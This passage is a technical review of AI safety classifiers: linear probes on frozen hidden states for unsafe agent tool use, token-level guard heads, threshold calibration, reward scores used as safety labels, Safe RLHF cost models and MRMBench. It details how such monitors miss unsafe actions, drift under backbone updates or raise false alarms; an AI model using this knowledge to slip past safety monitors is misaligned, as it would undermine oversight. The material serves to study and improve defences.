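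### Unsafe tool use

*Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) applies probes to agents, which are language models that act by calling software tools. An agent's action can be unsafe even if nothing in the conversation sounds harmful. For example, a user might ask an agent only to review an invoice, but the agent pays the right vendor the right amount.

The TACIT method runs the full record of an agent's messages and actions through a frozen language model and classifies the hidden states. The simplest version is a linear probe on one layer, and a larger version combines several layers. The table shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes, over six benchmarks. In the last column, the TACIT heads were trained without data from the benchmark they were tested on.

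| Classifier | Trained on all six benchmarks | Tested on an unseen benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on frozen Qwen3-4B | 80.7% | 62.6% |
| Multi-layer head on frozen Qwen3-4B | 86.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, fully trained on the same data | 84.2% | – |
| AgentDoG-4B, as released | 62.3% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3Guard-4B, as released | 38.4% | 40.8% |

TACIT's large lead over the guard models in the first column overstates its advantage, because the guard models had not been trained on the benchmarks' training data. On unseen benchmarks, the linear probe led AgentDoG, a guard model for agents, by only 1.5 points. A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B scored 58.3%, below AgentDoG.

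The comparison with full training is fairer. The linear probe was 3.5 points worse than full training on Qwen and 4.2 points worse on Llama. The multi-layer head did better than full training on Qwen and about as well on Llama. These results, from an average of only 5,700 training records, resemble the reward-model results, where frozen features were most competitive when data were scarce. Fitting the probe took 0.36 hours, compared with 2.11 for full training.

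Jiao and Anderson also found information in guard models' hidden states that wasn't reflected in the models' verdicts. They compared pairs of records that differed only in the description of the tool the agent called. The guard models' own scores ranked these pairs no better than chance, but a single direction in their hidden states ranked up to 94% of them correctly. That direction was almost perpendicular to the one for harmful content, so a head trained only on harmful content could easily miss unsafe tool use.

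### A linear head on a trained backbone

HaloGuard 2.0 similarly places a linear head on the final hidden state of Qwen3.5-0.8B and scores an answer token by token as another model writes it. But its developers trained the backbone and the head together, so its results are not evidence about frozen features. It is also a separate network, so running it alongside the model that writes the answers takes additional compute.

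The classifier's training labels mark tokens as safe until the point where the harm begins and unsafe after it, and the cross-entropy loss gives extra weight to tokens near that point. In the first training set, 98% of the unsafe answers were harmful from the first token, so the classifier could do well by judging the prompt and ignoring the answer. The developers tested whether it did this on 332 prompts, each with one safe and one unsafe answer. The classifier flagged only the unsafe answer in 13.9% of cases, both answers in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%.

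A head trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs that share a prompt can't learn this shortcut in its simplest form, because a score based on the prompt alone is the same for both answers and cancels out. HaloGuard's developers kept the cross-entropy loss but used similar pairs to correct the problem. They trained a copy of the classifier on 106,043 more answers, matching each safe answer with an unsafe one to the same prompt, and averaged the weights of the two versions. Average F1 on six benchmarks rose from 72.8% to 83.6%, about equal to the best Qwen3Guard models, which are five to ten times larger and need the complete answer. The developers used errors on those same benchmarks to decide what the new data should cover, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

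### Thresholds and false alarms

Safety heads and reward heads both require choosing a layer and a pooling method, and both save the most computation when they reuse existing hidden states. Guan and colleagues estimate that their best probe for monitoring answers in progress needs about 4.5 million operations per answer when it reuses these states, compared with 3.4 trillion for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard.

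A safety head also needs a threshold that remains valid on new text. Guan and colleagues fitted four linear probes to one layer of Qwen2.5-32B and compared them with two text classifiers, Qwen3Guard and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with LoRA on the same data as the probes. They chose each threshold to give a 5% false-positive rate on a small calibration set, then measured the actual rate on 829 other answers:

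| Classifier | AUROC | Unsafe answers caught | Actual false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over tokens | 0.982 | 98.6% | 19.0% |
| Probe, last token | 0.972 | 95.4% | 10.4% |
| Probe, highest 16-token average | 0.971 | 96.2% | 12.2% |
| Probe, attention | 0.965 | 96.8% | 14.5% |
| Trained Qwen 7B | 0.995 | 98.3% | 6.2% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 96.8% | 5.6% |

The probes' false-positive rates ranged from 2.5% to 6.8% when the target was 1%. The probe with the highest AUROC had almost four times the target rate. Its AUROC was only slightly below those of the text classifiers, whose false-positive rates stayed close to the target.

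The calibration set contained only 51 safe answers, so the threshold for a 5% target depended on the two or three highest-scoring ones. If those answers were independent, chance alone would rarely turn a 5% target into an actual rate of 19%. But the researchers kept answers to the same prompt together when splitting the data, so the 51 may represent fewer independent cases. The text classifiers used the same calibration set and stayed much closer to the target, probably because they separated safe from unsafe answers more widely and left fewer safe ones near the threshold.

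The false-positive rate can also change with the kind of text. HaloGuard 2.0 uses the same decision rule on every dataset, but its false-positive rate ranges from 0% on HarmBench to 27% on Aegis 2.0. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that a threshold chosen on one dataset didn't transfer to another. On a separate set of prompts, its probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

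Updating the backbone can also shift safety scores relative to a fixed threshold. Suppose an update adds the same vector $v$ to every hidden state. Every safety score then changes by $w\cdot v$. The order of the scores and the AUROC stay the same, but the number of texts that cross the threshold can change. If safe texts have normally distributed scores and the threshold was set for 1% false positives, an upward shift of half a standard deviation raises the rate to 3.4%. A reward head would rank answers as before, because the shift cancels within each pair.

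Real updates change hidden states in more complicated ways. The study of distilled models found that probes trained on a base model kept similar AUROC on its successors, even though the direction that separated harmful prompts had rotated by up to 35 degrees. Stable AUROC doesn't guarantee a stable threshold, so *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines the threshold by applying a probe's old weights, standardisation values and threshold to the updated model.

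Because most traffic is harmless, most of a classifier's alarms can be false even when its false-positive rate is very low. If 100 of a million answers are unsafe and a classifier catches 95 of them, a false-positive rate of 0.05% still produces about 500 false alarms, roughly five for every correct one.

Checking such a low rate takes many safe examples. If a classifier flags none of *n* independent safe texts, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false-positive rate is about 3/*n*. That bound is nearly 6% for 51 texts, and lowering it to 0.05% would take about 6,000 texts with no false positives.

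## Can a reward score be used as a safety label?

A reward model trained only on comparisons between answers to the same prompt may rank those answers well by harmfulness, but its scores have no common zero point. As a result, no single threshold is guaranteed to separate safe answers from unsafe ones across prompts. Developers can set a common zero point by also training the model on answers labeled safe or unsafe.

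### An undetermined offset for every prompt

Let $r(x,y)$ be the score of answer *y* to prompt *x*, and let $c(x)$ be any amount that depends only on the prompt. Define a second reward model by $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$. For any preference pair,

$$r'(x,y^+)-r'(x,y^-) = \big[r(x,y^+)+c(x)\big]-\big[r(x,y^-)+c(x)\big] = r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)$$

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Adding an amount $c(x)$ to the reward of every answer to prompt $x$ leaves this difference unchanged, so the original and shifted reward models have the same loss on every pair. The amount can vary by prompt, such as +3 for one and −10 for the next. For any threshold, $c(x)$ can therefore be high enough that every answer to a prompt clears it, or low enough that none does.

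The scores below show how this defeats a threshold. Subtracting 1.5 from both scores for the harmful prompt gives the last column:

| Prompt | Answer | Correct label | Original score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | First answer | Safe | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Harmless | Second answer | Safe | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Harmful | Refusal | Safe | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Harmful | Compliant answer | Unsafe | 0.9 | −0.6 |

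No threshold on the original scores labels all four answers correctly, because it would have to be above 0.9 to flag the compliant answer and no higher than 0.4 to pass the second harmless one. With the adjusted scores, a threshold of zero labels all four correctly. In both columns, the predicted preference is 69% for the first harmless answer over the second and 75% for the refusal over the compliant answer.

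Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, describe the Bradley–Terry model as underdetermined for this reason. The ambiguity does no damage in the usual applications of reward models. Best-of-N sampling compares answers to a single prompt, so the offset cancels. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) shows that it also makes no difference to reinforcement learning with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. Under that penalty, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

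$$\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Adding $c(x)$ to the reward multiplies this quantity by the same factor for every answer to the prompt, and the factor disappears when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. A developer could therefore train and use a reward model successfully without noticing that its offsets were unsuitable for a threshold.

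Changing the offsets can help only if the reward model already ranks safe answers above unsafe ones within each prompt. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A full answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. A reward model trained on helpfulness alone would rank the full answer higher, and no offset $c(x)$ could reverse that order.

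Even comparisons of harmfulness often don't show where the boundary between safe and unsafe is. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report in *Llama 2* that both answers were safe in 47% of Meta's safety preference pairs and both were unsafe in 35%. Only the other 18% paired a safe answer with an unsafe one.

### Zero points without safety labels

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* recommends adding a calibration layer, which converts reward scores into probabilities, before using them for safety decisions. A simple version fits $p = \sigma(\alpha r + \gamma)$ to labelled answers, where p is the probability that an answer is safe, r is its reward score, and α and γ are constants. This can make the probabilities accurate on average, but it can't correct offsets that differ between prompts. If the layer's only input is the score and its output rises with the score, an unsafe answer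 that scores 0.9 on one prompt will still get a higher probability of being safe than a safe answer that scores 0.4 on another. To correct this, the layer would also need information about the prompt.

Eisenstein and colleagues fix the offset by adding a small penalty to the loss,

$$\eta\,\big(r(x,y^+)+r(x,y^-)\big)^2$$

where η sets its weight. They wanted to combine the scores of several reward models, and taking the lowest or the median score would be meaningless if each model had its own offsets. The penalty is smallest when the two scores add up to zero. It would change the harmless prompt's scores in the table to 0.4 and −0.4, and the harmful prompt's to 0.55 and −0.55. A threshold of zero would then flag a safe answer, because zero now marks the midpoint between two answers, whether or not either is harmful.

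Another approach measures each answer against a reference answer to the same prompt. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, count an answer as harmless if a harmlessness reward model prefers it to a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". The adjusted score is

$$r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\text{ref}})$$

and any $c(x)$ cancels. If the refusal in the table served as the reference, the compliant answer would score 0.9 − 2.0 = −1.1 and count as unsafe.

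This rule could be too strict for harmless prompts. A refusal is rarely harmful, so a soup recipe might score just below the reference refusal and count as unsafe. Allowing answers to score slightly below the reference would help, but developers would need labelled examples to set the margin. Wang and colleagues used the rule to train a language model, so their results don't show how accurately the rule labels answers.

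Comparisons across prompts, which Sun, Shen and Ton tested, would also constrain the offsets. Suppose an annotator judges the second harmless answer in the table to be safer than the compliant one. The original scores give this judgement a probability of 38% and the adjusted scores 73%, so the adjusted scores have a lower loss. If enough comparisons connected all the prompts, only one constant, common to every prompt, would remain undetermined. A small set of safety labels could then be enough to choose a threshold.

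### Prompt features and the linear head

A linear head on frozen features has less freedom, because it can add an offset only if some combination of the features supplies it. In principle, the features could supply a very useful one. Suppose that the representation has two entries, a general measure of answer quality and a feature *g* that equals 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones:

| Answer | Representation | Score with *w* = (1, 0) | Score with *w* = (1, −1.5) |
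|---|---|---|---|
| First harmless answer | (1.2, 0) | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Second harmless answer | (0.4, 0) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Refusal | (2.0, 1) | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Compliant answer | (0.9, 1) | 0.9 | −0.6 |

A weight of −1.5 on *g* would make zero a working threshold, but training on pairs doesn't produce this weight. The differences between the paired representations are (0.8, 0) and (1.1, 0), and each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of such a difference to *w*. If the weights start at zero, the weight on *g* therefore stays at zero.

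The same holds for any number of features. After any number of steps from zero, the weights have the form

$$w=\sum_i a_i\,d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the representations in pair *i* and $a_i$ is a number. Let *u* be a direction along which the two answers in every training pair have the same value, so that $u\cdot d_i=0$ for all *i*. Then

$$w\cdot u=\sum_i a_i\,(d_i\cdot u)=0$$

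and the head gives that direction no weight. *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (2017) makes this argument for least-squares regression. It carries over to the Bradley–Terry loss because the gradient for each pair is again a multiple of $d_i$.

Training for longer doesn't change the result. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues prove in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) that if a linear head can fit every training label and has no penalty on its weights, the direction of *w* slowly approaches the one that separates the data by the widest margin. That direction is also a combination of the differences $d_i$, so it has no component along *u*.

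Other training set-ups can give *u* some weight, though not for any reason connected with safety:

- If the weights start at random values, the component along *u* keeps its random starting value unless a penalty on the size of *w* shrinks it.
- Adam, a popular optimiser, scales the step for each weight separately. Take the earlier pair with *d* = (1, −0.5), and let *u* = (0.5, 1), which is perpendicular to *d*. Adam's first step from zero is roughly proportional to (1, −1), which has a non-zero component along *u*.

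*On Generalization of Adaptive Methods for Over-parameterized Linear Regression* (2020) similarly finds that Adam and related methods reach different solutions from plain gradient descent. In the table above, however, Adam would also leave the weight on *g* at zero, because its gradient is always zero.

Giving *u* no weight doesn't make the scores comparable across prompts. A feature that helps to rank answers, such as length, may be higher on average for some prompts than for others, which adds an offset to their scores. Directions that reflect only the prompt are also probably rare in a real hidden state, because attention mixes information from the prompt and the answer. A direction that reflects mostly the prompt gets its weight from whatever small differences the answers show along it. The resulting offset is a by-product of ranking and may have little to do with harm.

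The features may still contain the missing information. Meyoyan and Del Corro's heads detected harmful prompts well from a frozen Llama, so at least some backbones clearly represent a prompt's harmfulness. A safety head can use this information because prompt features don't cancel in its loss. If a reward head classifies safety poorly, a developer can fit a second head to the same stored vectors before concluding that the backbone is inadequate.

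### Llama 2's threshold

Touvron and colleagues at Meta used a threshold on a reward score when they trained Llama 2. They had two fully trained reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. In reinforcement learning, the reward for an answer was its safety score if that score was below 0.15 or if annotators had tagged the prompt as likely to draw unsafe answers. Otherwise, it was the helpfulness score. The safety scores had passed through a sigmoid, so 0.15 corresponds to a raw score of about −1.7.

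On Meta's safety test set, this threshold had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55, so it missed 45% of the unsafe answers. It may have been adequate for reinforcement learning, since the safety score applied to tagged prompts regardless of the threshold, but it would be a poor choice as the only safeguard for a public product.

The proportions in Meta's preference data imply that about 44% of the answers were unsafe. If the test set had the same mix, the threshold flagged about 5% of the safe answers. At the same error rates, precision would fall from 89% to about 9% on traffic where only 1% of answers are unsafe.

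A threshold could work as well as it did because Meta also had safety labels. An appendix to *Llama 2* compares the safety reward model with and without an added loss for telling safe answers from unsafe ones:

| Measure on Meta's safety test set | Without safety loss | With safety loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy, all pairs | 63.7% | 64.5% |
| Pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer | 93.0% | 94.3% |
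| Pairs with two safe answers | 56.0% | 56.9% |
| Pairs with two unsafe answers | 59.5% | 59.9% |
| Unsafe answers scoring below 0.5 | 73.0% | 90.4% |

The added loss raised pairwise accuracy by less than a point but raised the share of unsafe answers caught by 17 points. This is expected if the labels mainly move scores relative to the threshold rather than change their order within each prompt. Meta's final safety reward model has the same pairwise accuracy in the main results, 64.5%, which suggests that Meta trained it with the added loss.

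The comparison reports recall but not precision, so the improvement could have come partly from flagging more answers of every kind. The result for the model without the safety loss is hard to interpret for the same reason. If the scores in each pair were centred on zero, one answer per pair would fall below the threshold, and this would catch about 59% of the unsafe answers with Meta's mix of pairs. The model's actual recall of 73% may mean that it had learned something about which prompts are dangerous, or only that its scores were low overall.

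Touvron and colleagues also argue that their reward scores are meaningful for single answers, even though the models were trained on pairwise comparisons. Three annotators rated the quality of each answer on a seven-point scale, and the average reward rose with the rating. Touvron and colleagues therefore call the reward models well calibrated. But calibration usually requires predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies, which is a stronger property than a rising average. The average could rise with quality even if many individual answers fell on the wrong side of a threshold.

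Another of Meta's experiments suggests that a threshold chosen for one reward model may not work for another. For the helpfulness model, the researchers tried a loss that requires a wider score gap when annotators strongly prefer one answer. Accuracy rose only from 62.5% to about 63%, but the scores moved towards the two extremes. The same threshold could therefore flag a different share of answers even though the model's ranking accuracy barely changed.

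### Safe RLHF's cost model

Dai and colleagues built safety labels into the main loss. Their cost model gives more harmful answers higher scores, with zero as the intended boundary between safe and unsafe. Annotators first labelled each answer, calling it safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violations and self-harm. They then compared answers to the same prompt for harmfulness and, separately, for helpfulness.

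For a pair in which $y_a$ is more harmful than $y_b$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(C_a-C_b\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_a C_a\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_b C_b\big)$$

where $C_a$ and $C_b$ are the two costs, and *s* is +1 for an answer labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The ranking term, at the start, is the Bradley–Terry loss. It falls as the cost of the more harmful answer rises above that of the other. The two sign terms fall as unsafe answers move above zero and safe ones below it. They are the same as the cross-entropy loss for a safety classifier with a predicted probability of harm of σ(*C*).

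Dai and colleagues explain the sign terms with an imagined answer, $y_0$, that lies exactly on the boundary and always has a cost of zero. The Bradley–Terry probability that an answer is more harmful than $y_0$ is

$$\sigma(C-0)=\sigma(C)$$

Labeling an answer "unsafe" therefore works like ranking it as more harmful than $y_0$, and labeling it "safe" works like ranking it as less harmful. Nobody has to write $y_0$. Its cost is the same for every prompt, so it gives all prompts a common zero point, unlike a stock refusal, whose score can vary from prompt to prompt.

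The earlier example shows the effect. Reversing the sign of the original rewards gives costs of −2.0 for the refusal and −0.9 for the compliant answer, so both count as safe. Adding 1.5 gives −0.5 and 0.6, which are on the correct sides of zero:

| | Original costs | Adjusted costs |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking term | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Sign term, refusal | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Sign term, compliant answer | 1.24 | 0.44 |
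| Total loss | 1.66 | 1.20 |

Both sets of costs have the same Bradley–Terry loss, but the set that works with a threshold of zero has a lower complete loss.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model in full on this loss. They did so in three rounds, each with new answers from the latest version of the language model they were making safer:

| Cost model | Pairs ranked correctly | Answers labelled correctly |
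|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 74.5% | 95.6% |
| Round 2 | 76.1% | 84.5% |
| Round 3 | 74.2% | 85.9% |
| Trained on all rounds | 70.4% | 85.8% |

The cost models were better at labelling answers than at ranking them. Ranking can require a choice between two harmless answers or two harmful ones, and annotators agreed on only 66.5% of the safety comparisons. Labelling accuracy fell after the first round, perhaps because Dai and colleagues then added prompts that people had written to draw out unsafe answers. The researchers kept the ranking term because the cost also had to guide reinforcement learning, and training against a plain safety classifier's output improved harmlessness less.

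Reinforcement learning limited the average cost instead of applying the boundary to each answer, so some answers could be unsafe even when the average was within the limit. For example, two answers with costs of 4 and −6 have an average cost of −1, although the first is unsafe. The researchers set the limit at zero in the first round and lowered it to −3 in the next two, which left more room for error.

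### Do the comparisons overwhelm the labels?

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues object in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) that the ranking term can push a safe answer's cost above zero. With *K* answers to a prompt, there are *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs but only *K* safety labels. Five answers give ten pairs and five labels, and the imbalance grows with *K*. If two answers are safe but one is slightly worse, the comparisons raise the worse one's cost, and there may be too few labels to keep it below zero.

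Their example fixes the cost of a very safe answer at $C_1=-0.9$ and finds the best cost, $C_2$, for a safe answer that is slightly more harmful. With *N* comparisons and *K* labels, the part of the loss that depends on $C_2$ is

$$-N\log\sigma(C_2-C_1)-K\log\sigma(-C_2)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\sigma(C_2)=\frac{N}{K}\,\sigma(C_1-C_2)$$

With ten comparisons and five labels, the solution is about 0.1, so the cost model would call a safe answer unsafe.

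This is not the loss that Dai and colleagues published. Theirs is an average over pairs, and every pair includes the labels of both answers. With five answers, each answer appears in four pairs, so its label counts four times. In the example, *N* comparisons involving the second answer therefore come with *N* copies of its label. *N* replaces *K*, the ratio becomes 1, and

$$\sigma(C_2)=\sigma(C_1-C_2)\quad\Rightarrow\quad C_2=\frac{C_1}{2}=-0.45$$

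The second answer correctly has a higher cost than the first, but its cost stays on the safe side of zero no matter how many comparisons there are.

The published loss keeps safe answers below zero more generally, provided each cost can vary freely and annotators never rank an unsafe answer as less harmful than a safe one. Suppose some safe answers had positive costs, and take the one with the highest cost. When it is the more harmful answer in a pair, the other answer is also safe and has an equal or lower cost, so the ranking term pushes the highest cost up with a gradient of size at most 0.5. The safety label in the same pair pushes it down with a gradient of size σ(*C*), which is more than 0.5 for any positive cost. When it is the less harmful answer, both the ranking term and the label push its cost down. Lowering the cost would therefore reduce the loss, so a positive cost can't be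 optimal. The penalty on large costs that Dai and colleagues added in the later rounds also pushes positive costs down.

Pandit and colleagues' example also depends on holding $C_1$ at −0.9. If both costs could move, lowering them by the same amount would leave the ranking term unchanged and reduce the loss from both labels. Costs of −20 and −10 satisfy the comparison and both labels almost perfectly. The comparisons and labels conflict only when something limits how far the costs can spread, such as a size penalty or the model's capacity. Under such a limit, the objection could apply if a developer counted each label once per answer instead of once per pair.

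The ranking term makes the cost less reliable as a probability. In the corrected example, σ(−0.45) is 0.39, so treating the cost as a classifier's output would imply a 39% chance of harm for an answer that annotators labelled safe. A developer who needs probabilities should calibrate the costs on separate labels.

A real cost model can still raise too many false alarms, because its answers share the same weights and new text may differ from the training data. Pandit and colleagues found that the Safe RLHF cost model did so on a large scale. It gave a positive cost to a reply that told the user to call a locksmith, and to another that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical" and advised against it. They also had it judge 1,000 answers from the Safe RLHF language model:

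| Cost model | Answers passed as safe | Passed answers that human experts judged safe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 |
| *Certifiable Safe RLHF* | 786 | 714 |

The experts judged at least 714 of the answers safe, so the Safe RLHF cost model must have flagged at least 628 safe answers. This is hard to reconcile with the roughly 86% accuracy Dai and colleagues reported on their own test data, and it suggests that zero was a poor threshold for the new answers.

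These results don't show that the ranking term was responsible. Pandit and colleagues also blame sensitivity to alarming keywords, which would explain the two flagged replies. Their replacement differs from the original in several ways besides its loss. They used Llama-2-7B-chat as the backbone, trained only its last six layers and a new head, and labelled 2,500 examples under their own definition of harm. A fairer test would be to train the original cost model twice on the same answers and labels, once with the ranking term and once without it, and compare the false-positive rates on new text.

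## Does preference training make harm easier to read from the features?

Training a language model as a reward model often makes harm easier to read from its features, at least for models built on Llama 3. In the most direct test, a linear classifier on one such reward model's features told harmful answers from harmless ones with 90.9% accuracy, compared with 80.4% for the related chat model. Accuracy dropped sharply for a few other reward models in the same test, but the classifier probably learned almost nothing in those cases, so the drops aren't good evidence about the features.

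### A harm classifier on frozen reward models

Huo and colleagues ran this test as part of MRMBench, a benchmark that examines a reward model's features instead of its scores. They froze a trained reward model, discarded its scoring head and fit a new linear classifier to the top-layer hidden state of the last token. They did this for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

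The harmlessness data are 12,215 training answers and 1,000 test answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, where each answer has a harm grade from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). The easy version of the task has two classes, with grades 1 to 3 all counted as harmful. The hard version has three classes, with grade 1 as its own class. The data for the other five qualities come from HelpSteer, a set of answers that people rated from 0 to 4.

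The published class counts don't quite fit this description. The two-class training set has 5,727 harmful and 6,488 harmless answers. Moving the minor-harm answers into their own class should shrink the harmful class, but the three-class version also has 5,727 harmful answers. The 950 minor-harm answers seem to come from the harmless class, in which case the two-class task separates serious harm from everything else.

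The table shows accuracy in percent for eight of the reward models and the baselines listed with them:

| Reward model | Baseline | Two classes, reward model | Two classes, baseline | Three classes, reward model | Three classes, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPM-Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.9 | 80.4 | 87.3 | 75.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 89.0 | 80.4 | 85.6 | 75.6 |
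| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 83.2 | 77.1 | 81.4 | 72.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Gemma-2-27B | 87.2 | 70.2 | 82.3 | 65.2 |
| GPM-Gemma-2B | Gemma-2-2B | 74.0 | 68.7 | 73.6 | 68.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 67.3 | 68.6 | 79.3 | 72.0 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | Gemma-2-2B | 54.5 | 68.7 | 45.5 | 68.4 |
| UltraRM-13B | Llama-2-13B-Chat | 54.5 | 78.1 | 48.0 | 73.1 |

With 1,000 test answers, a score of 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so sampling error can't explain the larger differences. The results for 8-billion-parameter models are the most consistent. All eleven reward models of that size scored between 81.5% and 90.9% on the two-class task, above both baselines.

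### What the baselines are

According to the paper's main text, the baselines were trained as reward models on preference data, but according to the captions of the full results, they were not. The captions are probably right, because the tables list the baselines under the names of the models that Meta, Google and Mistral released, and the discussion contrasts Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a reward model made from it.

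On that reading, the baselines are ordinary language models, frozen without further training. Most are chat models, so they have probably already had some preference training. The 10.5-point gain for GPM-Llama-3.1-8B would then measure the effect of reward-model training on top of Meta's own training. The two Gemma baselines have the names of versions that Google released without chat training, so the 17-point gain for the 27B Skywork model may include the effect of ordinary chat training. Huo and colleagues also group models by size, and a reward model isn't always built from the baseline listed beside it.

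The choice of layer may put the baselines at a disadvantage. Huo and colleagues tried four layers in each of two reward models and found that the top one worked best, but they report no such comparison for the baselines. On models trained to write text, probes a few layers below the top have sometimes done better than probes on the top layer. Some of the gain may therefore come from training that moves information about harm to the top layer, when a probe could already have found that information in a middle layer of the chat model.

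The reward models could also benefit from earlier training on similar data. Huo and colleagues tested on the dataset's original validation split and tried to exclude such models, but their list still includes ArmoRM, whose developers used PKU-SafeRLHF. This overlap doesn't affect the results, because the developers used the data only to train parts that MRMBench discards. If another model's backbone was trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, however, its features may suit that dataset's questions and labelling rules better than they suit harm in general.

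A probe may also succeed by relying on the question rather than the answer. One harmful example in the training data answers a request for ways to track another person's location, and one harmless example answers a question about taking brownies to a school cake drive. These two are easy to tell apart from the questions alone. If many examples are like this, higher accuracy could mean that reward training makes dangerous subjects easier to recognise, which is less useful for classifying answers.

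### Classifiers that ignored the features

RM-Gemma-2B, UltraRM-13B and a 3-billion-parameter reward model built on OpenLLaMA all scored exactly 54.5% on two-class harmlessness. Unrelated models could get the same score if their classifiers gave every answer the same label, because accuracy would then equal that label's share of the test set, whatever the features contain. The paper doesn't give the test set's class balance, but 53.1% of the training answers count as harmless, which is close to 54.5%.

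The other five tasks support this explanation:

| | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Gemma-2B | 54.5 | 71.7 | 74.5 | 72.5 | 90.9 | 82.2 |
| OpenLLaMA 3B reward model | 54.5 | 71.7 | 74.5 | 72.7 | 91.1 | 82.2 |
| UltraRM-13B | 54.5 | 74.5 | 72.6 | 90.9 | 82.2 | 71.7 |
| Commoner class, share of training data | 53.1 | 58.2 | 60.4 | 68.2 | 86.6 | 75.2 |

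RM-Gemma-2B and the OpenLLaMA model have almost identical rows. UltraRM's row contains nearly the same six numbers, but with 71.7 last instead of second, which looks like a column-order mistake. The training shares are lower, possibly because Huo and colleagues selected the training data to balance the classes.

The problem extends beyond these three. Eleven reward models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, and seven scored exactly 82.2% on verbosity. All the baselines scored below 90.9% on complexity, so a reward model could beat them on that task even if its classifier ignored the features. GPM-Llama-3.1-8B also scored 90.9% on harmlessness, but the match is a coincidence, since a constant answer would score only about 54.5% on that task.

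RM-Gemma-2B's three-class score of 45.5% fits the same pattern. Severe harm is the most common class in the three-class training data, and 45.5% is exactly 100% minus 54.5%. A classifier that labeled every answer severely harmful would get this score if the "harmful" class in the two-class test consisted entirely of severe harm, as the training counts suggest.

The RM-Mistral-7B results have a different problem. Accuracy was 67.3% with two classes and 79.3% with three. Merging two labels can't make a correct prediction wrong, so the three-class classifier would have scored at least 79.3% on the two-class task if both used the same test answers. The features therefore contained information that the two-class classifier missed. RM-Mistral-7B appears slightly worse than its baseline with two classes but 7.3 points better with three.

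The likely cause is too little training. Huo and colleagues train for only 96 updates, one pass through the data in batches of 128, and choose the best of three learning rates of at most 0.00005. With Adam, each weight would move by at most about 0.005. How well such a short run fits the data depends on the size of the hidden states, which reward training can change. Standardising the features and training to convergence, as Kirin did for preference heads, would remove most of this dependence.

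Comparing ArmoRM with FsfairX provides a check on the remaining noise. According to Wang and colleagues, ArmoRM's frozen backbone came from an existing reward model with a RewardBench score of 83.6. The released model's page, RLHFlow's *ArmoRM Llama3 8B v0.1*, lists that reward model as FsfairX. MRMBench discards everything above the backbone, so the two should score the same. Both scored 83.2% on two-class harmlessness, but their helpfulness scores were 67.5% and 66.0%. Refitting a classifier on identical features can apparently change its score by 1.5 points.

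The gains of 6 to 10 points on Llama 3 and 3.1 are well above that, and they are more credible than the losses because a classifier can't reach 90% on this task without using the features. Short training could still exaggerate the gains. If reward training makes the difference between harmful and harmless answers larger, a classifier will find it in fewer steps, even if a fully trained classifier on the chat model would do almost as well.

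### Do the classifiers predict how trained models behave?

Huo and colleagues also tested whether accuracy on MRMBench predicts the results of reinforcement learning. They trained ten reward models on between 50,000 and 400,000 preference pairs from Unified-Feedback, using two backbones, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They then used each reward model to train the same 8-billion-parameter language model with reinforcement learning. A judge compared the language model's answers before and after this training. The harmlessness questions came from XSTest.

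For every quality, the correlation between three-class accuracy and the share of comparisons won was above 0.8. With only ten reward models, a correlation of 0.8 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.34 to 0.95 if the models were independent. They differed only in backbone and amount of data, and a larger backbone or more data could improve both the classifier's accuracy and the trained model without one improvement causing the other. For harmlessness, the judge was instructed to consider only which response was less harmful, so refusing XSTest's innocent questions was not penalized.

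In the same experiment, the average MRMBench score correlated more strongly with general answer quality (0.89) than RM-Bench (0.78) or RewardBench (0.34) did. This suggests that features can contain useful information about a reward model that its rankings don't, though the advantage over RM-Bench is small given so few models.

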